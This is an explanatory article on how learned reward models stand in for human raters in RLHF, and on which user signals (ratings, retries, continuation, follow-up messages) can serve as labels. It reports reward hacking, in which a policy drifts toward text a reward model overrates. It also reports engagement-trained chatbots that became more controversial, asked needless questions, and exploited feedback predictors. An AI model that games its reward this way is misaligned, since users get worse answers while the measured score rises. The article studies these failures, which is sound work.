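# Predicting user feedback with a learned reward model when human raters are unavailable

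## How a reward model stands in for human raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of what it produces. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can calculate the reward for a chess game or an arithmetic problem, but not for a request to reword a letter to a landlord, so in that case the reward has to come from people in some way. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have all been trained with RLHF.

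In practice, people judge only a sample of responses, and developers use those judgments to train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts how people would judge it. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns from those scores. In the original method, the people are raters whom a company pays to judge responses under written guidelines. A product's users are a different group with different habits, but a reward model can learn from their feedback too, and a developer with few or no raters may have little other data to use.

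### Why training needs a predictor

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using human opinion as the reward. Using that opinion directly would have been "prohibitively expensive", since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers. The network then supplied the reward for behavior the contractors never saw. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

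Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their policy, a version of GPT-2, wrote two million responses during a training run, while humans supplied 5,000 comparisons for the task of continuing a passage in a given style and 60,000 for summarising. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and the policy then wrote 256,000 responses for the reward model to score. Raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

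A company could perhaps pay people to rate 256,000 responses. At a minute each, reading them would take about 4,300 hours, or about three weeks of full-time work for forty people. Timing is the harder obstacle. InstructGPT's training updated the policy after each batch of 512 responses, so the next batch could not be generated until the last one had been scored. With human raters, training would have had to pause 500 times while they read. Old ratings don't solve this by themselves, because each applies only to the response that was rated, and a predictor is needed to extend them to new responses.

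### The procedure, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet, and fine-tuned it on example answers that raters had written. That gave them a starting model able to follow instructions passably. The feedback training proper then goes like this:

1. Sample responses. The starting model writes several responses to the same prompt, between four and nine in the case of InstructGPT.
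2. Collect comparisons. A rater ranks the responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one careful reading of a prompt yields a good deal of data.
3. Train the reward model. It takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Training adjusts it until the response that the rater preferred tends to get the higher number.
4. Train the policy. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards what scores well, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

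Developers can go round again, with comparisons of the new policy's responses, a fresh reward model and more training.

Ziegler and colleagues used rankings rather than absolute scores because they found in early experiments that people struggled to score consistently, and tests on synthetic tasks showed comparisons to be almost as useful. Christiano and colleagues likewise found comparisons easier for people in some domains. However, a comparison gives only an order, and the training algorithm needs a number.

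### From comparisons to scores

The usual bridge between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

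If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the first. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate each player's chance of winning.

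To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss over the collected pairs, with $y_w$ for the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the example, if the rater chose the response with the score of 2.0, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong. If many raters see pairs of this sort and split 73 to 27, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1.0. The size of a gap therefore depends on how often raters disagree. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the raters' own example answers averaged zero.

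The model is a fairly severe simplification. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula always predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It cannot represent circular preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* contrasts this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem, which shows that a single utility score can represent a person's preferences if they obey a few axioms, including transitivity. According to the lecture, essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that must be reduced to one number. People also make mistakes, even when one option is far better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. The method still works despite these limitations, but they make each score a kind of average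 over people, moods and criteria.

### Training the policy on predicted scores

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $D$ is a collection of prompts, and $y$ is the policy's response to a prompt $x$. The score $r(x,y)$ comes from the reward model, whose parameters stay fixed for now. The fraction is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting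 model.

Suppose a response is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the policy is 10% more likely than the starting model to choose each one. The logarithm of the fraction is then about 19. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the value for InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.38, so the training algorithm receives a reward of 1.62 for a response with a score of 2.0. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually add the score once, at the end of the response, and spread the penalty over the tokens.

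The penalty is there mainly because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on, which came mostly from the starting model. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Without a penalty, the policy tends to move towards text that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the score rises because of a flaw in the reward rather than better work. Ziegler and colleagues list two further uses for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked raters to judge.

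Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their model worse at some standard language tests. Strengthening the penalty by raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not repair the damage, and it reduced the reward significantly. They largely fixed the problem by adding a term to the objective that kept training the policy to predict ordinary text. The penalty also limits how far the policy can go in acting on a mistake in the reward model, but it does not correct the mistake.

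### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

When a program can check an answer, as with a maths problem or code that must pass tests, developers increasingly use the program's result as the reward instead of a learned score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, advises making tasks checkable whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned reward model is an approximation that is wrong in places. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

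Another recent option for open-ended tasks is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good response. An LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to evaluate responses, checks each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Rubrics are often combined with other sources of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used program checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, and got better results with both than with either alone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports on large-scale training with rubrics, program checks and model-written evaluations.

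The same paper describes reward models trained on preferences as broadly applicable but opaque, and dependent on a supply of preference data. This description helps explain why they are still used. A test suite doesn't measure whether people liked an answer, and a rubric contains only someone's prior opinion of what they ought to like. A developer who wants to know how people actually respond needs evidence from people, and a reward model is still the obvious way to apply that evidence to answers nobody has rated.

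### Three ways to lack a human judgement

A developer can be short of human judgements for quite different reasons. In the ordinary case raters exist but cannot judge each new response. The labels are then the ones the developer wanted, and the only trouble is how far they stretch. More labels help, especially if they follow the policy as it changes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run on fresh comparisons, and in summarising Reddit posts raters preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had seen only the starting model's output. (In the simpler style tasks it made no difference.)

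Other reward models learn from users' behaviour instead of raters' labels. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict heart reactions to a chatbot's messages, and used it alongside rater-trained reward models for helpfulness and safety. The method is almost the same, but the score means something different. A rater compares responses side by side to answer a question the developer chose, whereas a user who taps a heart or asks for a new answer has usually seen only one response and acts for private reasons.

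Most users leave no feedback. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of messages received a heart. For the rest, the developer knows what the chatbot wrote but has to guess what the reader thought of it. This differs from predicting feedback on a new response that nobody has read, because here a reader may have liked the message without reacting. The propensity, which is the probability that a user acts on an opinion in a way that the product records, also varies between messages. Suppose that 60 in 100 users like a plain technical answer and 1% of those react, while 40 in 100 like a warm goodbye and 10% of those react. The goodbye collects almost seven times as many hearts even though fewer people like it.

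A developer can face several shortages at once. Without raters, the developer must predict how users would react to responses that nobody has seen, using records from the small minority of users who reacted to other responses.

### What users do, think and need

Because "feedback" can mean many things, this section distinguishes what a user does, what the user thinks of the response, what benefits the user, and what the reward model predicts.

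For example, a user might ask a chatbot for the deadline to appeal against a tax bill and get a friendly, confident answer that is wrong by a month. The user copies the date into a calendar and taps the thumbs-up. The user behaves as if the answer is good and believes it is, but the wrong date harms the user's interests. A reward model that gave this response a 90% chance of positive feedback made a good prediction, but training on that prediction will produce more answers like it.

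Users' behaviour, opinions and interests do not always match. Pleased users may stay silent, and someone may copy poor code in order to repair it. Users may also approve of an answer they cannot check, or like something that does them no good. Han and colleagues describe heart reactions as a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They also found that their reward model sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores, since users seldom react warmly to a refusal even when it is right.

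Human ratings are also an imperfect measure of what users want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what a user had wanted. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarising policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and that raters preferred its summaries even to reference summaries by human writers. One possible reason is that some raters looked for copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same pool of raters who trained it shows whether the model fits their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what matters.

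Developers can tell raters what to prioritize, but they can't instruct the public. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most tasks. Learning from users removes the need to guess what the person asking had in mind, but developers lose that control, and collecting more user feedback doesn't restore it. With more thumbs-ups to learn from, the reward model predicts users' reactions more accurately, but a thumbs-up is still no better evidence that an answer, such as a tax deadline, is correct.

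## Which user behaviour to use as a label

A developer without raters must decide which user behaviours to treat as approval. A poor choice worsens the reward model and everything trained on its scores.

### The candidates

The table lists the signals that products most often log. None of them has only one possible cause.

| Signal | What the log records | Delay | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
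| Star rating | A grade, usually because the product asked for one | Seconds | The user's opinion of the product as a whole |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one response | Seconds to minutes | Relief that a long conversation finally worked |
| Heart or other reaction | A feeling about one message | Seconds | A friendly goodbye |
| Regenerating | A request for another answer to the same prompt | Seconds | Curiosity, or a wish for several options |
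| Continuing | Another message from the user | Seconds to minutes | A mistake that the user has to correct |
| Copying | Text taken out of the response | Seconds to minutes | A plan to repair the text or check it elsewhere |
| Clicking | A link or search result opened | Seconds | A misleading title |
| Accepting an edit | A suggestion inserted into the user's file | Seconds | Fixing a rough draft is quicker than typing |
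| Keeping an edit | Accepted text that is still there later | Minutes to days | Nobody has looked at it again |
| Returning another day | A new visit | A day to a month | Habit, or a deadline |

Ratings are the easiest label to interpret but the hardest to collect. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant at Google, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from a self-selected group, who may react mostly to notably helpful or notably bad responses, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude.

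Even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can be ambiguous. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) asked people what it would mean if a filled thumb icon became unfilled when they clicked it again. Some would have assumed a glitch, and others would have worried that their feedback was lost. A developer who finds two clicks in the log therefore can't be sure whether the user was withdrawing the rating or trying to make sure it had registered.

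Whether the user writes again provides a label for every response, but dissatisfied users write again as well as satisfied ones. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (2024) sorted the follow-up messages in search conversations by type. Satisfaction was lower where users clarified an earlier query, excluded or replaced a condition, or criticised the response. Counting any further message as approval would give a positive label in all of these cases.

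Copying suggests that the user found something worth taking, so it seems like better evidence, but how often people copy depends heavily on the task. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy from an open-ended chat, even when they enjoy it. A model trained on copying could therefore learn to prefer text that looks like reference material.

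Clicks have given search engines a lot of useful feedback, and several kinds can be distinguished. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) separates clicks on an answer, clicks that expand it, and clicks on results outside it, which may mean that the answer fell short. Most chatbots have no equivalent because the answer is already on the screen, with nothing to click.

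Code editors can record both whether a user accepts a suggestion and whether the user keeps the accepted text. GitHub first optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions (*The road to better completions*). It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. Among Copilot users who answered an early survey, however, acceptance rate was a better predictor of how productive they felt than the persistence of accepted code was.

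### Four tests for a signal

Han and colleagues, who predicted heart reactions at Meta, chose their signal by asking whether it was common enough, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that selection "often begins with 'vibes'" and that they checked quality afterwards by examining how the resulting models behaved. Their caution that signals not tied to particular responses are much harder to model is in effect a fourth criterion.

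The number of labels a developer can collect depends on how many people use the product. At Cider Chat's rate, a developer would need about 1.7 million turns to collect 10,000 ratings, and the 372 users in the sample would take about eight years to produce them. Meta could use hearts, which are even rarer, only because its chatbot has so much traffic. A small company may have to use behaviour that every conversation generates.

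Hearts indicate sentiment much more clearly than continuing the conversation does. Han and colleagues tested the link to long-term satisfaction and found that users who gave more hearts or thumbs-ups on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, since someone who already likes chatbots may both give hearts and come back.

Returning another day is the behaviour closest to what a company wants, but it fails the fourth test. Suppose a user reads 40 responses on Monday and opens the app again on Tuesday. All 40 get a positive label, including any that annoyed the user, and a reward model has to learn from millions of such cases which kinds of response affected whether users came back. Retention is more useful for checking a signal than for labelling responses. A developer can train on a more immediate signal and then run an A/B test to see whether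 more users come back.

### Star ratings and search queries at eBay

Star ratings seem to be the safest choice, because the user reads something and grades it. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried them on eBay's machine translations of product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who held the mouse over a translated title saw the original and were invited to rate the translation out of five stars. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

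Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings were essentially uncorrelated with the shoppers' (−0.05). For example, shoppers gave one title for bean seeds 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66. The experts also barely agreed with each other, so part of the problem was the task of rating product titles, which are mostly strings of keywords. Shoppers may also have been rating the photograph, the product or their last purchase rather than the title.

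The training results were no better. Kreutzer and colleagues measured translations with BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. Their starting system scored 28.4. Training it on the star ratings gave 28.2, and so did training it on randomly shuffled ratings. Training only on the five-star translations, treated as correct, gave 34.4, but a random selection of the same size gave 34.2 and the full set gave 34.5. The system had never seen product titles before, so training on them helped regardless of how the translations were rated.

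Their second signal came from shoppers searching in Spanish. eBay translated each query into English, searched for products, and translated their titles into Spanish. When a shopper clicked on a title, the researchers stored it with the query, and during training they rewarded words in a translation that matched words in the query. One shopper searched for *candado bicicleta*, a bicycle lock, and clicked on a title in which the system had translated "lock" as *cerradura*. Only one of the two query words matched, so a translation containing *candado* would get a higher reward. After removing cases where the query translation or the search had probably failed, they kept 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

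With this reward, the translated titles contained 68.1% of the query words, against 63.2% for a system trained on the same translations without it. BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5, though a measure of how much editing a translation needs improved by about one point. Most of the gain was therefore in what the reward measured, which is a reasonable goal for a search page. The click alone would not have been enough, because it only identified titles that someone had found relevant. The query supplied the wording, and most chat products don't have this second piece of evidence.

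### Chai's engagement labels

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the company trained reward models for it without any paid raters. They began with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels, because ordinary conversational data had made it bland. Then they labelled its responses from the logs in three ways:

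- By continuation: a response is positive if the user sends at least K more messages after it.
- By retries: a response is negative if the user regenerates it, and positive otherwise.
- By stars: the app asks for a rating of one to four stars on 5% of responses, and a response is positive if it reaches a chosen number.

Take a conversation of ten turns, each made up of a user's message and the bot's response, with K set to 3. Three more messages follow response 7, so it is positive, and so are the six before it. Two messages follow response 8, one follows response 9 and none follows response 10, so those three are negative. (The paper's formula puts response 8 in both groups, apparently by mistake. Its verbal description gives the labels here.)

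Now suppose the user wanted a bedtime story from a pirate, got a good one in response 10, and went to sleep happy. The labels would be the same, so response 10 would be a false negative, meaning a good response that the rule marks as bad. Responses 8 and 9 may well be false negatives too. In Chai's logs, a daily message limit caused the same error. Users who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day, and conversation lengths show a spike at 70. The rule marks the last responses before that limit as bad, even though the app forced those users to stop.

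The rule also marks K responses as negative in every sufficiently long conversation, even a good one. That is 30% of the responses in the ten-turn example and 3% in a hundred-turn conversation. The label therefore partly reflects how close a response was to the end of the conversation, and a reward model can predict it fairly well by recognising goodbyes. A larger K includes earlier responses that may have started to bore the user, but it also mislabels more good ones. The researchers tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best, though their text gives the size of the improvement only as "X%".

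The dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a bot response, so a ten-turn conversation appears in it ten times. The reward models were versions of GPT-2 with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and an added layer that gives the probability of a positive label. Chai used their scores to choose between responses, not to train the policy. The bot generated four responses to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score. Choosing from 16 responses instead of four made conversations another 14% longer, but it cost more to run, and slower replies discouraged users. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

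The researchers compared a bot using each reward model with the same bot without one, on randomly assigned users. With the continuation label and K set to 1, they increased the training data from 62,000 examples to 24 million. Each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average conversation length, which reached 50% with the full set. However, about 14 points of the growth in the gain came from changing how much of the conversation the model read, a change made at the step to 8 million examples. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points.

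A 30-day test on new users compared the labels. The figures are changes relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Using continuation as the label lengthened conversations most but improved retention least, perhaps because a user may keep typing to an irritating bot and not come back the next week. Predicting retries barely changed conversation length, but it increased the number of users still there a month later by about twice as much. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the combined label's advantage over retries alone is uncertain, but the gap between those two and continuation is less likely to be due to chance.

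This makes the paper's summary a little misleading. It reports conversations up to 70% longer, which "translates to" an increase in retention of more than 30%. But the retention figure comes from the test above, where conversations were 17% longer, and the largest gain in length in the paper's tables is 51%. Both retention and length are also reported as relative increases, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward model would raise that to about 13.

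Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating 84% of the time, so most of the information was in the few low ratings. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%.

All of these are measures of engagement. Irvine and colleagues report how long people talked and whether they returned, but not how the bot's responses had changed.

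### How the signal changed BlenderBot

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used public logs containing 3.1 million responses, dated August 2022 to January 2023, from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had put online. For each signal, they trained a separate classifier to predict it, had BlenderBot write 20 candidate responses, and picked the one that the classifier scored highest. Paid crowdworkers then compared that response with an ordinary BlenderBot response, and a language model checked both for unwanted qualities.

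In the table, the preference column is the percentage of comparisons that the new response won minus the percentage that it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The reply has at least 5 words and isn't negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
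| The reply has at least 5 words and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing responses that were likely to get a reply made BlenderBot more controversial and less friendly, and crowdworkers didn't like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that such responses may provoke people into answering. The samples were small (49 of 200 responses, or 24.5%, against 34 for the ordinary bot), so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the difference between signals is consistent. Labels that took account of the user's mood reduced both problems, while those based on replying or on length alone didn't reduce either.

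Predicting long user replies produced the best-liked responses, but these responses were also among the most unfriendly. A long reply can be a story about the user's holiday or, as the researchers note, a tirade against the bot. Every signal also increased the share of responses in which the bot asked for information, from 32.5% to as much as 60%. Asking a question is an easy way to get a reply, even from a user who didn't want to be asked.

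Chai's continuation label with K = 1 is the same as the first signal in the table. Chai found that it made conversations much longer, while Pang and colleagues found that it did not improve quality as judged by a reader. The studies used different platforms and models, but both findings can be true because a bot can hold people's attention without giving better responses. A developer who picks this label should check the responses as well as the engagement figures.

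The experiment also supports the test about particular responses. On data where guessing would be right half the time, the classifiers Pang and colleagues used were right between 60% and 76% of the time. They dropped two other labels, the number of messages and the number of words the user would send in the rest of the conversation, because accuracy stayed below 60%. Both labels count what the user does even ten messages later, which has little to do with any one response.

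Labels based on mood also have a drawback. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a bot steered away from controversy may avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or an unhappy event in the user's life, where a good response would not produce joy.

### What later work changed

More recent projects rely less on user signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 generations of the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, a product much like Chai's. They built predictors for five signals: another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only the continuation and thumbs-up predictors, and only as extra scores when selecting good responses for fine-tuning. The main reward came from paid annotators.

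They had found that the predictors were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. When the model asked a useful clarifying question, users tended to save their thumbs-up for the concrete answer that came later, so the predictor scored wordy answers above questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, when users were saying thanks or good night. The balance of positive and negative labels differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor could score a response by recognising the type. It also gave too much weight to how pleased the user had seemed in earlier turns.

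A thumbs-up shows clear sentiment, but Nie and colleagues observed that users often give it for the whole conversation, even though it is recorded as a rating of the last response. This weakens the case for treating explicit ratings as clean labels, even where a product has plenty of them.

Other researchers are looking for signals that don't depend on users choosing to react. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded mouse and eye movements while people read and evaluated responses. A policy trained on preferences predicted partly from these signals improved more than one trained with an ordinary text-based reward model. Mouse movements are available at scale, but few users have eye trackers. Behaviour also varied widely between people and depended strongly on response length, so a predictor could easily mistake a long answer for an interesting one. For copying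 and similar actions, Wang and colleagues estimate how likely a user was to act at all.

### Permission to use the logs

A signal is useful only if the provider may train on it, which depends on the product and account type. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would use data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train its models unless users opted out. GitHub does not train its models on data from the Business and Enterprise plans. Users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement stay opted out.

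The permission covers most of the data a reward model for code would need. GitHub lists the suggestions that a user accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and interactions with chat and other features. It does not train on private repositories "at rest" (stored code that nobody is working on with Copilot), but code from a private repository can enter the training data while its owner is using Copilot. GitHub may share the data with its parent company, Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. Before the change, GitHub had trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages.

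A rating can also affect how long a provider keeps a conversation. According to *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic can keep a Claude conversation longer if the user has rated it with a thumbs up or down. Nie and colleagues describe automatic checks at Meta that remove identifying information from logs before annotators see them or a model trains on them.

Exclusions and opt-outs also limit whose data is available for training. A reward model trained on Copilot logs under these terms would learn from people with individual accounts but not from developers who use Copilot through a company plan, even though the resulting model may serve both.

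## Reading feedback out of users' messages

A user who asks for Python code and gets C++ will often write back to point this out. That message is evidence about the previous response, and developers can collect it without a rating button. If they can interpret such messages in bulk, they can label ordinary conversations, which even a small product has.

The labelling uses four pieces of a conversation: the history, the user's request, the response, and the user's next message. An LLM judge reads the next message and gives the response a label. The developer then trains a reward model to predict that label from the first three pieces alone, since the new responses that it will score have no reply yet. (The system in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) instead trains agents live on users' replies.)

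### What counts as feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted feedback messages into five types. Four are reactions to a response that fell short: the user rephrases the request, points out an error with a correction, points out an error without one, or asks for clarification. The fifth is praise. One of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Only 9 were praise, perhaps because users can get a better answer by complaining but gain nothing by saying thanks.

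An LLM flagged 134 passages as feedback in the same conversations, and 58 of them matched the researcher's. The other 76 counted as false alarms, although the researchers thought many of them were debatable. The LLM also missed over 40% of the feedback.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) got better agreement by giving GPT-4 a list of 18 criteria, such as gratitude or a request for revision. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4's agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the experts' agreement with one another. The conversations came from WildChat, a corpus built by offering people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their chat logs. About 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained feedback.

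Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback in the same corpus, WildChat. They annotated 34 conversations message by message, using the five types above, and counted feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. A request for missing detail is feedback under that scheme, but another labeller might take it for a new question. Their LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, was unreliable on such cases. When choosing between positive, negative and no feedback, it agreed with the human labels 55% of the time, and only 30% of the messages it marked as negative had a negative human label.

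Newer judges are more capable, but users' messages can be vague. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), several participants found it hard to explain why a response was wrong, and users' feedback often lacked the detail needed to act on it.

### From WildChat to 186,000 labels

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model entirely on labels of this kind. They took English and Chinese conversations from WildChat and removed those that needed images, tools or outside documents, along with very short and very long ones. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classed about 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand. Of the neutral messages, 86% were new requests unrelated to the response, and the other 14% were related questions that might hint at what the user thought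 of it.

For the dataset itself, the same judge sorted messages into five categories:

| Category | A message of this kind | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is no use to me." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You left out the second condition." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "And what's the capital of Peru?" | None |
| Positive engagement | "Great idea, could it work for a bigger garden?" | 3 |
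| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, that fixed it." | 4 |

The judge was instructed to choose the neutral category unless the evidence was strong. This avoids some false labels but misses responses that users liked but didn't comment on, so Peng and colleagues added a second step to find them. Suppose a user asks for a three-day plan for Lisbon, then asks for a version for rainy weather, and says thanks for the second plan. The message after the first plan is neutral, but the method relabels that plan as positive because the two requests are similar and the user gave thanks for the second plan. It does this whenever the requests are within two turns of each other and a standard measure of similarity in meaning exceeds 0.6. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. The researchers examined 20 cases and found that 90% supported the assumption behind the relabeling.

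In a third step, Peng and colleagues looked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected about 572 labels. Finally, they dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 examples.

These figures imply roughly 55,000 positive labels, or three in ten. Dropping the neutral messages from the first sample would have left about one positive in eighteen. Most of the positive labels therefore come from the broader "engagement" category and the search for hidden positives, rather than from open praise. These labels rely on the judge or a similarity score to infer that the user was pleased.

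The judge's instructions also allow it to infer labels from the quality of the response. If a user's message is unclear, the judge may mark a good response as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. The dataset presents these labels as user feedback, but they record the judge's assessment of the response.

LLM judges are poor at guessing what a particular user thinks. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with the ratings that 90 people had given to responses in their own planning conversations. Ordinary LLM judges' scores had a correlation of between 0.13 and 0.21 with those ratings. Giving judges a summary of each person's past ratings and preferences raised the correlation to 0.36. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges tried to predict whether researchers had liked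 parts of reports tailored to them, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

Judges match outside observers much better than they match users. In *GAUGE* (2026), two judges agreed closely with annotators who rated satisfaction from transcripts (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85), but the annotators' ratings were unrelated to whether the AI agent had completed its task. A label based on a judge's view of the response is probably closer to an observer's opinion than to the user's.

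### How 572 labels changed the treatment of refusals

In the third step, gpt-oss-120b searched the negative examples for refusals of harmful requests, to find complaints about justified refusals. The labels it corrected make up only 0.3% of the final data.

Peng and colleagues trained two four-billion-parameter versions, one with this step and one without, and tested both on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. On the part where the request is sensitive and the refusal is the right choice, the model trained without the corrections was right 28.5% of the time, and the model trained with them 90.4%.

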